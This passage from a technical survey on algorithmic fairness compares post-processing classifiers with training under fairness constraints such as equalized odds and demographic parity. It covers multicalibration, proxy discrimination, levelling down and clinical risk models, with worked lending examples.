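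These two results are Proposition 5.2 and Theorem 5.6 in the full version of Hardt and colleagues' paper, and Proposition 4.2 and Theorem 4.5 in the shorter conference version.

### A classifier that outputs only the group

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed cases in which post-processing does very badly. In the simplest one, half of all applicants repay, and the lender knows only each applicant's group and one feature X, both coded 1 or 0. Suppose the group matches the outcome for 90% of applicants and X matches it for 80%. Among people with the same outcome, group and X are unrelated. For 1,000 applicants, this gives the following numbers.

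| Group | X | Repay | Default | True probability of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 360 | 10 | 0.973 |
| 1 | 0 | 90 | 40 | 0.692 |
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 90 | 0.308 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 360 | 0.027 |

Suppose the lender trains a yes-or-no classifier on the 0-1 loss, which counts every wrong decision as 1 and every right one as 0. The best classifier accepts whenever repayment is more likely than not, so it accepts everyone in group 1 and no one in group 0, whatever their X. Its error rate is only 10%, but its true positive rate is 100% in group 1 and 0% in group 0.

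The lender now tries to correct this classifier for equalized odds. The classifier gives everyone in a group the same output, so the lender can only accept a random share of each group, and equalized odds requires the two shares to be equal. Since half of the applicants repay, the error rate is 50%, no better than refusing everyone.

The lender could have done much better by accepting everyone with X = 1. This rule accepts 80% of the good borrowers and 20% of the bad ones in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds with an error rate of 20%. The gap would be even larger if the group matched the outcome 99% of the time and X matched it 98% of the time. The rule based on X would then be wrong for 2% of applicants, and the corrected classifier would still be wrong for 50%.

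The correction fails because the classifier has discarded the score. If the lender had kept the four probabilities in the table, it could set a threshold of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0. In group 1, it would then accept the applicants at 0.973 and refuse those at 0.692, and in group 0 it would accept those at 0.308 and refuse those at 0.027. These are the same decisions as those based on X. Hardt and colleagues' theorem still holds, but it does not apply to a classifier that has reduced the probabilities to yes or no. Their bound does not help either, because the distance between this classifier's output and the true probabilities is 1, the largest possible value.

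The hinge loss, used to train support vector machines, leads to the same failure, because the predictor that minimizes it also reduces each probability to a yes or a no. Squared loss, by contrast, is lowest when the score equals the true probability. In *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022) cite this example as a reason to post-process scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. A buyer who receives only yes-or-no outputs from a vendor cannot post-process the scores.

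### A score that has lost the feature

A second example from Woodworth and colleagues shows that keeping the score is not always enough. The applicants are the same, but the lender now trains a linear score on squared loss. Without further restrictions, the best linear score is about

0.03 + 0.67 × group + 0.28 × X

which reproduces the four true probabilities, so group thresholds would work.

However, developers often limit the size of the weights to keep a model from fitting accidents in its training data. Suppose the absolute values of the two weights may add up to at most 0.3. The group predicts repayment better than X does, so the best use of this small budget is to spend all of it on the group. The score becomes

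0.35 + 0.3 × group

and X drops out. In this example, that happens whenever the limit is below about 0.38.

Everyone in group 1 now has a score of 0.65 and everyone in group 0 has a score of 0.35. No choice of thresholds can recover X from these scores, and correcting them for equalized odds again leaves a constant. A constant score of 0.5 has a squared loss of 0.25, whereas the score 0.35 + 0.3 × X satisfies equalized odds under the same limit on the weights and has a squared loss of 0.18. The same thing happens if the model is limited to one feature, because training then selects the group, giving a score of 0.1 + 0.8 × group.

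In this case, constraining the training helps. A learner that had to satisfy equalized odds would have used its limited capacity on X. Leaving the group attribute out of the inputs would also have worked here, but only because no other feature encodes the group. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that developers generally have to take the constraint into account during training. Their examples prove that ignoring it can make predictions much worse, but both examples are artificial. Only experiments can show how often real predictors lose information in this way.

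### Constraining the training, then correcting the outputs

Woodworth and colleagues recommend doing both, with half of the data for each step:

1. On the first half, find the predictor with the fewest errors among those whose true and false positive rates differ between groups by no more than a small tolerance.
2. On the second half, correct its outputs with a version of Hardt and colleagues' linear program, to reduce the remaining gap.

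The first step prevents the predictor from relying on the group alone. In the example with 1,000 applicants, a strict tolerance would rule out the classifier that outputs the group and lead the learner to X. The second step then reduces accuracy only slightly, because correcting a yes-or-no predictor never raises the error rate by more than the gap it closes. If the rates differ by 3 points after training, equalizing them lowers accuracy by at most 3 points. The classifier that outputs the group had a gap of 100 points, so its 40-point loss was within this limit.

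The second step is useful because a constraint imposed during training may hold only on the training data. Woodworth and colleagues show that after the first step alone, the gap on new people can grow with the complexity of the model class, because some of the many predictors in a complex class satisfy the constraint on the training records by chance. The second step involves only four probabilities, so chance matters much less there. The limit that the full procedure can guarantee on the gap depends on the number of records in the smallest combination of group and outcome, not on the complexity of the model. Guaranteeing a given limit takes about as much data as checking whether a single predictor meets it.

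The main difficulty is that finding the predictor in the first step would take too long for almost any interesting type of model. Woodworth and colleagues also prove, under a standard kind of assumption about hard problems, that no efficient method always finds a nearly fair classifier about as good as the best fair linear one, even when the method minimizes the hinge loss instead of counting errors. Developers therefore have to approximate the first step, for instance with the reductions method, as Mozannar and colleagues do in their own two-step procedure. A lender who is not allowed to use the group attribute when making a decision has to stop after the first step.

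A weaker constraint avoids the computational problem. Woodworth and colleagues call it equalized correlations:

cov(score, group) × var(outcome) = cov(score, outcome) × cov(outcome, group)

Equalized correlations requires the score to be related to the group only as strongly as their relations to the outcome imply, but it uses only variances and covariances. For linear scores trained on squared loss without a limit on the weights, correcting the score afterwards is exactly as good as training under this constraint. In the example, the correction removes the group's weight and leaves 0.2 + 0.6 × X. But for most data, equalized correlations does not ensure equal error rates at any given threshold.

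### Scores that can serve many later constraints

A lender may not know in advance which constraint it will have to meet. If it trains under a constraint, it has to retrain whenever the constraint or its slack changes, and the reductions method trains many classifiers each time. The lender could instead learn a sufficiently informative score once and only choose new thresholds when the constraint changes. Since nobody can expect to learn the true probabilities exactly, researchers have looked for a weaker property that still makes a score informative enough.

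Ordinary calibration is too weak. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives the example of a hospital's risk score that is calibrated for patients as a whole but may be too high for older patients and too low for patients from a particular clinic. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration within every group on a list. The groups may overlap, and there may be too many to check one by one.

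The one-feature score above gives 0.9 to everyone in group 1 and 0.1 to everyone in group 0. These are the groups' actual repayment rates, so the score is perfectly calibrated in both groups. But in group 1, 97% of applicants with X = 1 repay, compared with only 69% of those with X = 0. If the list of groups includes "group 1 with X = 1", a multicalibrated score has to distinguish between these applicants, and thresholds can then recover the rule based on X.

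Globus-Harris and colleagues turned this idea into a general guarantee. The lender chooses a class of models as a benchmark, such as all small decision trees. The lender's score must be multicalibrated for the groups that later constraints will compare, for the people each model in the class would accept, and for the members of each group whom each model would accept. If the groups overlap, the score must also be calibrated for people on either side of certain thresholds. The lender can then satisfy a constraint by setting thresholds on the score, with an error rate close to the lowest that any model in the class achieves under the same constraint. Choosing the thresholds takes no new outcome data, because the lender uses the score in place of the outcomes.

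For equal false positive rates, the threshold has the form

(1 + s) / (2 + s)

where s is an extra price on wrongly accepting that applicant. Without a constraint s is 0 and the threshold is 1/2. In the example with 1,000 applicants, s = 6 in group 1 and s = −2/3 in group 0 give thresholds of 0.875 and 0.25, which again reproduce the decisions based on X. When groups overlap, s is a sum with one adjustable number per group. Ten overlapping groups therefore require ten numbers, while a separate threshold for every combination of memberships would require up to 1,024.

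Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues (2022), in *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization*, independently proved similar results for groups that do not overlap. An omnipredictor is a score that users can turn into good decisions for many different loss functions without retraining. Hu and colleagues add constraints on those decisions, including budgets such as a limited number of vaccines. For demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, combined with common loss functions, they require that the score be calibrated within each group and that its errors within each group be uncorrelated with the decisions of every model in the comparison class. The one-feature score is calibrated within each group, but its errors there are correlated with the decisions of at least one model in the class.

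An omnipredictor learned without constraints in mind does not have to pass either test. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, prove that its predictions can even be wrong on average. Suppose half of all cases are positive and no model in the comparison class can distinguish them from the negatives. Scoring everyone 0.5 is then about as good as using any of these models. Raising the score of every actual positive to 1 can only improve decisions, so the new score is still an omnipredictor. But the average score is 0.75, and only half of the cases are positive. A lender that treated these scores as probabilities when choosing thresholds would miscalculate its error rates.

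### What a multicalibrated score requires

Achieving multicalibration takes more data than achieving ordinary accuracy. According to Okoroafor, reaching a multicalibration error of ε for a finite list of groups takes about 1/ε³ cases with known outcomes, and no method can succeed with substantially fewer. Earlier methods that could handle very long lists efficiently needed 1/ε⁷ or more. Okoroafor's method needs about d/ε³, where d measures the complexity of the list. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, an error of 0.05 takes 8,000 cases at 1/ε³ and more than a billion at 1/ε⁷. Omnipredictors without constraints can be learned with 1/ε² cases, or 400 for the same error.

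An error of 0.05 is nowhere near small enough for Globus-Harris and colleagues' guarantee. If α is the multicalibration error, their bound on the extra error rate is

5α + 4√α

which is above 100% when α is 0.05. To bring it down to about 4 percentage points, α has to be 0.0001, and at a rate of 1/ε³ that would take a trillion cases. The theorem identifies what information a score has to retain, but at realistic sample sizes it gives no useful limit on the loss.

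Experiments are more encouraging. Globus-Harris and colleagues tested their thresholds on Pennsylvania census data, with overlapping groups defined by gender and race, using ordinary boosted trees that were not trained to be multicalibrated. With a limit of 0.01 on the violation, the largest violation was 0.0098 and the error rate was 19.9%. The limit is looser than it looks, because the constraint multiplies the gap between a group's false positive rate and the overall rate by the share of the population who belong to that group and are actual negatives. If that share is 2%, the gap can be as large as 50 percentage points. In *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, calibrating the predictors before post-processing them also led to fairer decisions, so even partial improvements in the score seem to help.

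A buyer may find it hard to check a vendor's claim that a score is multicalibrated. Okoroafor proves that for some lists of groups, estimating a finished score's multicalibration error is computationally harder than learning a multicalibrated score from scratch. Swap multicalibration, a stricter version, is easier to measure. A low swap error guarantees that the ordinary error is also low, but a high swap error does not prove that the ordinary error is high.

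Until recently, the methods that needed the least data produced random scores, which raise the same objections as lotteries over decisions. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, show how to produce deterministic scores with about as little data. They first use the data to narrow the range of possible scores for common combinations of features, and then fix the random draws in advance. Without the first step, fixing the draws can destroy calibration when many people share the same features.

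The lender must also choose the groups before training, although the method of Hu and colleagues lets it choose the loss and the constraints afterwards. If the lender trained its score with groups defined only by sex, the guarantee would not cover a later constraint that compares age groups. Globus-Harris and colleagues say their method assumes that group membership is well defined, that using it is legal and that the training data represent the population. If few members of a group ever received loans, a score can be multicalibrated on the lender's records and still be wrong about new applicants from that group.

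## When a constraint in training degrades what the model learns

In Woodworth and colleagues' examples, training without a constraint discarded a feature that the lender later needed to satisfy the constraint. Training under a constraint can also lose information, sometimes about the people the constraint is meant to help.

### Scores that no longer estimate a probability

If a score estimates a probability, a decision maker can keep using it when the relative harms of different errors change, because only the threshold depends on them. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) gives the example of a doctor deciding which patients should have chemotherapy. If missing a cancer is c times as bad as treating a healthy patient, the doctor minimizes the total harm by treating everyone whose chance of cancer is above 1 / (1 + c). With c = 4, the threshold is 20%. If a gentler drug raises c to 9, the threshold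 falls to 10%, and the doctor can keep using the same score.

A constraint in training can remove this flexibility. In an earlier example, repayment probabilities were spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 in group A, and between 0 and 0.8 in group B. A learner that knows the groups could satisfy demographic parity by subtracting 0.1 from every score in A and adding 0.1 to every score in B. Scores in both groups would then run from 0.1 to 0.9, and a threshold of 1/2 would accept half of each group.

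Now suppose the cost of a default rises to six times what a good loan earns. A lender who still reads the scores as probabilities would raise the threshold to 6/7, or about 0.86. The lender would then refuse an applicant in group A who has a 90% chance of repaying but a score of 0.8, and accept an applicant in group B who has a 78% chance but a score of 0.88. Loans like the one to the group B applicant would lose money on average.

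This lender could undo the shift if it knew about it. But after a neural network has trained under a penalty, nobody knows how far the penalty has moved each score. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) object in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that it is unclear what such scores mean. An unconstrained predictor may learn from prejudiced records, but its users at least know what it estimates and can correct for the prejudice when they make decisions.

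Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, turn this into a general argument for keeping fairness out of training. They model a planner who can admit a share C of all applicants and gives extra weight to good outcomes in a disadvantaged group. The planner chooses admission probabilities t(g, w) to maximize

Σ ψ(g) · θ(g, w) · t(g, w) · P(g, w), subject to Σ t(g, w) · P(g, w) ≤ C

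Here P(g, w) is the share of applicants who belong to group g and have features w, θ(g, w) is their expected outcome, and ψ(g) is the weight on their group. The best plan is to rank everyone by ψ · θ and admit people from the top until the places run out. Suppose the weights are 1 for group A and 1.25 for group B, and the last person admitted has a weighted value of 0.6. The threshold on θ is then 0.6 in group A and 0.48 in group B. The weights affect the thresholds but not θ, so planners should train the same predictor however much they care about equity. An earlier version of the argument, from 2018, also let the planner value the disadvantaged group's share of the places directly.

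Rambachan and colleagues find that biased records do not change this conclusion. If performance reviews underrate some workers, the planner should still predict the reviews as accurately as possible, using all features and the group attribute, and then adjust the predictions based on her beliefs about how reviews relate to productivity. She would ignore the reviews only if she thought they contained no information about productivity. Rambachan and colleagues recommend requiring private firms that may want to discriminate to disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule, with no other restriction on training.

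The argument depends on three conditions. The decision maker must be free to use group thresholds, which the law may forbid. People must also agree on which outcome matters, as the paper acknowledges. Finally, the predictor must be able to learn θ. The planner in the model can estimate a separate θ for every combination of group and features, whereas Woodworth and colleagues' lender faced a limit on its weights and used them on the wrong feature. The case for training without a constraint is therefore much stronger for flexible predictors with plenty of data than for small ones.

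### Rebuilding the group attribute from proxies

Removing the group attribute from the finished predictor's inputs makes no difference if the other features fully reveal it. If they only partly reveal it, a predictor trained under a fairness constraint favors people who resemble the disadvantaged group, whether or not they belong to it.

In the lending example, this reorders applicants. Without the group attribute, the threshold was 0.55 for someone with a 75% chance of being in group A, and by the same calculation it is 0.45 for someone with a 25% chance. Suppose two applicants are both in group B. One has a 52% chance of repaying but resembles group A, so the lender refuses her. The other has a 46% chance and resembles group B, so the lender accepts him. Without the constraint, the lender would have made the opposite decision in each case.

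Lipton and colleagues demonstrated this with 2,000 simulated job applicants. Men averaged 11 years of work experience and women 5, and women had longer hair. Past employers had hired on experience alone. A predictor trained with Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint came close to equal hiring rates for men and women by favoring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience and hired several long-haired men, reversing the unconstrained predictor's decision in each case.

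The researchers found the same pattern in about 9,000 real applications to a master's program in computer science. Reviewers had admitted men and women at nearly the same rate, so the researchers simulated discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted gender only slightly better than chance. On held-out applications, the constrained predictor rejected 43 applicants whom the unconstrained one would have admitted. Five of them were women, all with features more typical of male applicants.

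Group thresholds avoid this because they leave the order within each group unchanged. Lipton and colleagues prove that when the share accepted from each group is fixed, no rule that ignores the group attribute can be more accurate than applying a separate threshold to the true probabilities in each group. They also compare group thresholds with constrained training on five public datasets. The table shows the rate of positive predictions in the protected group as a percentage of the rate in the other group, so 100% means parity. The group thresholds have the same accuracy as constrained training.

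| Dataset | Unconstrained | Constrained training | Group thresholds | Accuracy: unconstrained, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 31% | 29% | 53% | 0.85, 0.85 |
| Marketing | 82% | 102% | 100% | 0.89, 0.89 |
| Credit | 88% | 85% | 100% | 0.82, 0.74 |
| Employee attrition | 65% | 69% | 100% | 0.87, 0.86 |
| Customer attrition | 49% | 84% | 100% | 0.80, 0.79 |

Some of the gap is due to the particular method. On the income and credit data, constrained training did not improve the ratio, and a covariance constraint is known to approximate parity only loosely. But the theorem applies to any method that hides the group attribute. Such methods also give developers an incentive to add features like hair length, which predict the group but not the outcome.

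Favoring proxies can also discourage the people the constraint is meant to help. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that in graduate admissions, a constrained predictor may favor applicants in fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in fields like machine learning. A woman who wants to study machine learning then has a lower chance of admission because few women have chosen that field.

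Part of the harm comes from withholding the group attribute from the model rather than from the constraint. In an example about diabetes screening, *Designing Equitable Algorithms* reports that a risk model without race and ethnicity would leave nearly 14% of Asian patients unscreened although they could expect to benefit. It would also screen about 9% of white patients who could expect to lose more than they gain. Adding a fairness constraint to such a model does not restore the information it needs to estimate each patient's risk.

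### Levelling down in trained models

An equality constraint requires two rates to match but doesn't specify what the common rate should be. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) explain in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that developers usually choose the most accurate predictor that satisfies the constraint. Changing uncertain decisions near the threshold reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such decisions. The most accurate solution therefore accepts more people in one group and fewer in the other.

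In the lending example, approving 50% of each group raised the error rate by 1.25 points. If the lender instead kept approving 62.5% of group A and lowered group B's threshold to 0.3 to match that rate, the error rate would rise by 2.5 points. Training for accuracy under the constraint leads to the first solution, even though the additional refusals in group A don't help group B.

Mittelstadt and colleagues consider it unacceptable in medicine to close a gap between groups by harming one without helping the other. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. A hospital could flag more borderline Black patients, accepting some false alarms to catch more cancers, until further false alarms would do too much harm. If a gap remained, the hospital could close it only by reclassifying some high-risk white patients as low-risk.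 More of their cancers would go unnoticed, and no Black patient would be better off.

To see how common levelling down is, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the Fairlearn library's introductory example, which applies Agarwal and colleagues' reductions method to the Adult data. They allowed deeper decision trees than the original code, so that the predictor could distinguish the groups. Each constraint, whether on acceptance rates, true positive rates or true negative rates, raised the worse-off group's rate and lowered the better-off group's. A pre-processing example from IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit had the same effect on German credit data. This is milder than levelling down in the strict sense, since one group gained. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to the other group's loss because the gain did not depend on it.

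One proposal is to replace equality with minimum rates, such as detecting at least 80% of future cancers in every group. A group already above the minimum then loses nothing. This works less well when places are scarce. If a clinic can screen only 1,000 people, giving a place to one patient means taking it from another, so lowering one group's rate does help the other. In lending, raising acceptance rates also leads to more defaults, which can harm borrowers as well as lenders.

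Fairness remedies can make large neural networks less accurate even for the group they are meant to help. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognize 13 attributes in the CelebA photos and compared their accuracy for men and women. They tested existing remedies, including oversampling, adversarial training, penalties and synthetic images. Every one lowered accuracy for the group that already had the lowest accuracy, and most narrowed the gap only by lowering the other group's accuracy more. All but one also lowered true positive rates, which equal opportunity compares.

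Zietlow and colleagues explain this by splitting each group's error into three parts: noise in the labels, bias from patterns the model cannot represent, and variance from having learned on a limited sample. A large network can fit almost any pattern, and each photo has only one label, so noise and bias nearly vanish. The gap in error between groups A and B is then roughly

|V(A) − V(B)|

where V is the part due to variance. As in Deng and colleagues' tests, a constraint measured on the training photos does nothing about this. But a network that guesses at random satisfies equal opportunity too, so anything that makes its predictions noisier will narrow the gap. Suppose the true positive rates are 90% and 80%, and a developer replaces a fifth of the decisions with coin flips. The rates fall to 82% and 74%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.

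A better remedy is to reduce the variance of the worst-served group. Zietlow and colleagues repeatedly checked which group had the lowest accuracy on held-out photos, then added synthetic photos of that group, made by blending similar faces, to the training data. One test used four groups, defined by gender and whether the person had the attribute in question. With 160,000 training photos, accuracy in the worst group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, and the gap in true positive rates between the sexes fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points. Overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

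With 10,000 photos and two groups, men and women, the method raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 85.7% to 85.9%, but the gap in true positive rates widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points. A developer who looked only at the gap would have rejected a model that was more accurate for the worst-served group. Zietlow and colleagues therefore recommend judging a model by its error on that group and collecting more data for the group where possible.

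### Penalties that make every group worse off

Penalties during training can degrade even simple models. Suppose training must choose between two models for two equally large groups. The first has losses of 0.3 and 0.4, and the second has a loss of 0.42 in both groups. If the objective is the average loss plus the gap between the groups, the first model scores 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.45 and the second scores 0.42. Training therefore selects the second model, even though it is worse for both groups.

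A fairness penalty in training can leave every group with a higher loss than necessary. In *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) trained logistic regression on three samples of census employment data, gradually strengthening a penalty for violating individual fairness. They compared the resulting models with the Pareto front of losses for men and women, which is the set of models where no other model lowers one group's loss without raising the other's. As the penalty grew, the models moved well away from the front in all three samples, so another model of the same type would have had lower losses for both men and women.

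Ordinary training does not have this problem. It minimizes the sum of the groups' losses, weighted by their shares of the data. If another model were better for one group and no worse for the other, its weighted sum would be lower, and training would have produced that model. The same reasoning holds for any positive weights on the groups, but not when the weights also depend on the outcome, as they do in the reductions method.

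Tanji and colleagues therefore train with one weight per group and use a second, outer optimization to find the weights that score best on a fairness measure. In their tests, this improved the measure more than other efficient methods did, without reducing accuracy on test data. Some unfairness may remain, because the fairest model on the front can still be less fair than one that is worse for both groups.

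However, a higher loss does not always mean that people are worse off. When a lender approves more people in group B to satisfy demographic parity, the predictor's loss for that group may rise because more of them default, but those who repay have still gained a loan. The objection to inefficient models is strongest where people need accurate predictions, as in diagnosis.

### Clinical risk models

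Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) report the largest set of experiments in medicine in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*. They used records of about 199,000 patients at Stanford, 8 million in an insurance database and 26,000 in intensive care in Boston. The outcomes included death in hospital, long stays and readmission within 30 days, and the group attributes were race and ethnicity, sex, and age. For each of 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute, they trained neural networks with penalties of ten different strengths for violating demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds.

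Without a penalty, the networks ranked patients much better in some groups than in others. The AUROC measures ranking as the probability that a patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than one who does not. For readmission at Stanford, it was 0.66 for Black patients, 0.71 for white patients and 0.78 for Asian patients. Even so, the scores were close to calibrated in every group.

With few exceptions, stronger penalties for violating equal opportunity and equalized odds steadily worsened ranking and loss in every group, and they generally worsened calibration too. Some penalties also failed to reduce the differences they targeted. For example, the strongest penalty on differences between the sexes in readmission scores, among patients who were readmitted, left a larger difference than no penalty.

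The effects of demographic parity were more mixed. For Black patients at Stanford, one penalty raised the AUROC for readmission from 0.66 to 0.69, possibly because it acted as a regularizer, which keeps a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data and matters most for small groups. But the evidence for a real improvement is thin. The Stanford data include 7,813 Black patients, of whom a tenth were in the test set and about 6% were readmitted within 30 days, so the estimate is based on about 45 readmissions. With so few cases, an AUROC of 0.66 has a margin of error of about 0.09, although comparing two models on the same patients is less noisy.

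The experiments may exaggerate how much damage constraints do in general. Pfohl and colleagues note that methods with explicit limits on constraint violations might do better than fixed penalties. They also kept the network settings that had worked best without a penalty, and these may not suit penalized training.

In later work, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, judged clinical models by net benefit. This measure counts the patients whom a doctor treats correctly and subtracts those treated needlessly, weighted by how harmful needless treatment is. With a treatment threshold of t, it is

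(true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients

If the threshold is 20%, a false positive counts a quarter as much as a true positive. A model that finds 60 sick patients in 1,000 and flags 120 healthy ones has a net benefit of 60 − 30 = 30 per 1,000 patients.

The review *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes experiments from 2022 that compared training that penalizes poor performance in the worst-served group with ordinary training followed by adjusting the thresholds. Including fairness in the training objective typically improved neither performance nor net benefit, and the researchers recommend adjusting thresholds instead. That advice assumes that a clinic is free to choose its thresholds and that its records measure the outcome equally well in every group.

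### When a constraint corrects faulty records

If the records are faulty, a constraint can make a predictor more accurate. Suppose a feature X, coded 1 or 0, predicts repayment equally well in two groups of 1,000 applicants. Accepting everyone with X = 1 is the best rule, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. The records for group A are accurate, but those for group B have one of two faults.

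| Group B | X = 1: repay, default | X = 0: repay, default |
|---|---|---|
| True outcomes | 400, 100 | 100, 400 |
| Four in five good borrowers missing | 80, 100 | 20, 400 |
| Three in five good borrowers recorded as defaulters | 160, 340 | 40, 460 |

With either fault, an unconstrained predictor that uses the group attribute refuses everyone in group B, because most of the group's recorded outcomes are defaults at every value of X. Judged by the true outcomes, these refusals are wrong for 500 of the 1,000 applicants.

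If good borrowers are missing at random, equalized odds solves the problem. The share of good borrowers with X = 1 does not change, so the best rule still has rates of 80% and 20% in the records of both groups. It also has the fewest recorded errors of any rule that satisfies the constraint, so training under equalized odds finds it, and the errors in group B fall from 500 to 200. Blum and Stangl proved more generally that, under certain conditions, training with equalized odds on data that underrepresent a group recovers the Bayes-optimal decisions.

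Equalized odds does not work if good borrowers are recorded as defaulters. It excludes the best rule, because that rule's false positive rate in the records is 42.5% (340 in 800) for group B and 20% for group A. Equal opportunity still allows the best rule, because the true positive rate remains 160 in 200, and training under equal opportunity selects it. Theеrror in the records therefore determines which constraint helps.

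This example is a reason to use a constraint when records are faulty, but not necessarily to impose it during training. With good borrowers missing, the scores in group B would be 0.44 for X = 1 and 0.05 for X = 0, so the lender could get the best rule after training by setting any threshold between them. A lender who knew the fault could also correct the scores directly, as Rambachan and colleagues recommend. If three in five good borrowers are mislabelled, a recorded repayment rate of 32% means a true rate of 32% / 0.4 = 80%. A lender who uses a constraint instead does not need to know the rate of mislabelling, but does need to be right that the best rule has equal error rates in both groups, which faulty records cannot confirm.

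Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested how well Blum and Stangl's result holds with limited data. They generated unbiased data, added bias to the training portion, and compared the models' predictions with the original outcomes. To enforce equalized odds, they trained logistic regression with the grid search version of the reductions method. Even these simple models needed a considerable amount of data to recover from underrepresentation. With smaller datasets and little or moderate bias, the constrained model came no closer to the best decisions than an unconstrained one.

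The constrained models also had trouble with other kinds of bias. When the groups had different base rates or different amounts of label noise, the best decisions violated equalized odds, so models constrained to satisfy it provably could not make them.

A constraint can also hide a flaw in the data. Akpinar and colleagues describe a hospital that uses past healthcare costs to decide who needs a special treatment. Members of a minority group with poor access to care have lower costs for the same illness. A predictor can satisfy equalized odds on the recorded costs and still select minority patients only when they are sicker than other patients.

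### How to look for damage

A developer can detect most of these problems by training a second predictor on the same data without the constraint, then comparing the two on records that neither was trained on.

1. **Calibration within each group.** Sort each group's cases into bands by score, and compare the average score in each band with the share of positive outcomes. An average over the whole group is not enough, because scores that are too high for some people can cancel out scores that are too low for others. If the constrained scores are miscalibrated but still rank people correctly, recalibrating them separately for each group solves the problem, provided the developer may use the group attribute.

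2. **Ranking within each group.** Compare each group's AUROC before and after the constraint. If it has fallen, the constrained predictor no longer distinguishes some people whom the other one could tell apart, and no recalibration or threshold can fix that. It also helps to list everyone whose decision changed. If the people newly rejected in a group have better prospects than those newly accepted in the same group, the predictor may be relying on proxies, as in the hair-length example. Unprocessing, which chooses group thresholds on the constrained scores for accuracy alone, is a further test of how much information they retain.

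3. **Each group's own loss.** Report the loss and error rates of every group before and after, not just the gap between them. If the gap has narrowed because all groups do worse, only the separate figures will show it. For clinical models, *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) recommends comparing each group's net benefit before and after a hospital introduces the model, with particular attention to the group that benefits least.

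Some differences in these comparisons will be due to chance, and chance does not affect all groups equally. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) found in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that when two groups share a linear predictor, limited data can increase one group's error while reducing the other's, even when the overall loss hardly changes. A developer who sees one group do worse should therefore retrain both predictors on several samples of the data before blaming the constraint. If the groups differ greatly and the developer has no other source of information about their features, Fallah and colleagues recommend collecting outcomes for similar numbers of people in each group, even when one group is much larger.

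## Comparing the two approaches on equal terms

The accuracy lost to a fairness constraint is the difference in accuracy between the best predictor a developer can build without the constraint and the best one that satisfies it. Researchers who propose a new training method often report that it loses less accuracy than post-processing. Cruz and Hardt argue that two common errors distort these comparisons: the methods start from different base models, and they leave gaps of different sizes between the groups.

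### Different scores and different slack

Base models differ widely in accuracy even on the same dataset. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) found in *FFB* that the accuracy reported for the Adult data varied by up to 17 percentage points between papers because researchers had prepared and split the data differently.

To see how this can mislead, take the earlier lending example. Repayment probabilities are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 in group A and between 0 and 0.8 in group B. A bank has enough data to learn these probabilities, but it trains under demographic parity, which lowers its scores by 0.1 in group A and raises them by 0.1 in group B. As before, it accepts half of each group, with an error rate of 30%. A credit union has fewer features, so its scores are less informative, though still calibrated. They run from 0.3 to 0.9 in group A and from 0.1 to 0.7 in group B. It trains without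 the constraint and then sets thresholds of 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B. It also accepts half of each group, but with an error rate of 35%. Training under the constraint appears to be 5 percentage points better.

Unprocessing shows where the 5 points come from. A researcher takes the bank's constrained scores and chooses a threshold for each group for accuracy alone. The most accurate thresholds are 0.4 in group A and 0.6 in group B, since a score at either threshold corresponds to a 50% chance of repayment.

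| | Error rate, thresholds chosen for accuracy alone | Error rate, equal acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, constrained training | 28.75% | 30% |
| Credit union, adjusted outputs | 33.3% | 35% |

The bank's scores were 4.6 points better before any fairness constraint was applied, and post-processing them would give the same 30% as training under the constraint did.

The other error is to compare methods that leave different gaps between the groups. Training methods usually leave some gap, while researchers have usually used post-processing to remove it completely. With the bank's scores, the error rate is 30% under exact parity but 29.2% with a 10-point gap in acceptance rates. A training method that left such a gap would look 0.8 points more accurate than exact post-processing, although the whole difference would be due to the gap. Cruz and Hardt's linear program avoids this error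 because it can find the best thresholds for whatever gap the training method left.

### A comparison of 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt then repeated the comparison without these errors. They used five prediction tasks from a US census survey: income, commuting time, health insurance coverage, moving house and employment. Each task had 0.6 to 2.3 million records, and they ran it once with four racial groups and once with only the two largest. They also used a medical survey of about 49,000 people to predict who would use many health services, which brought the total to six datasets and 11 scenarios.

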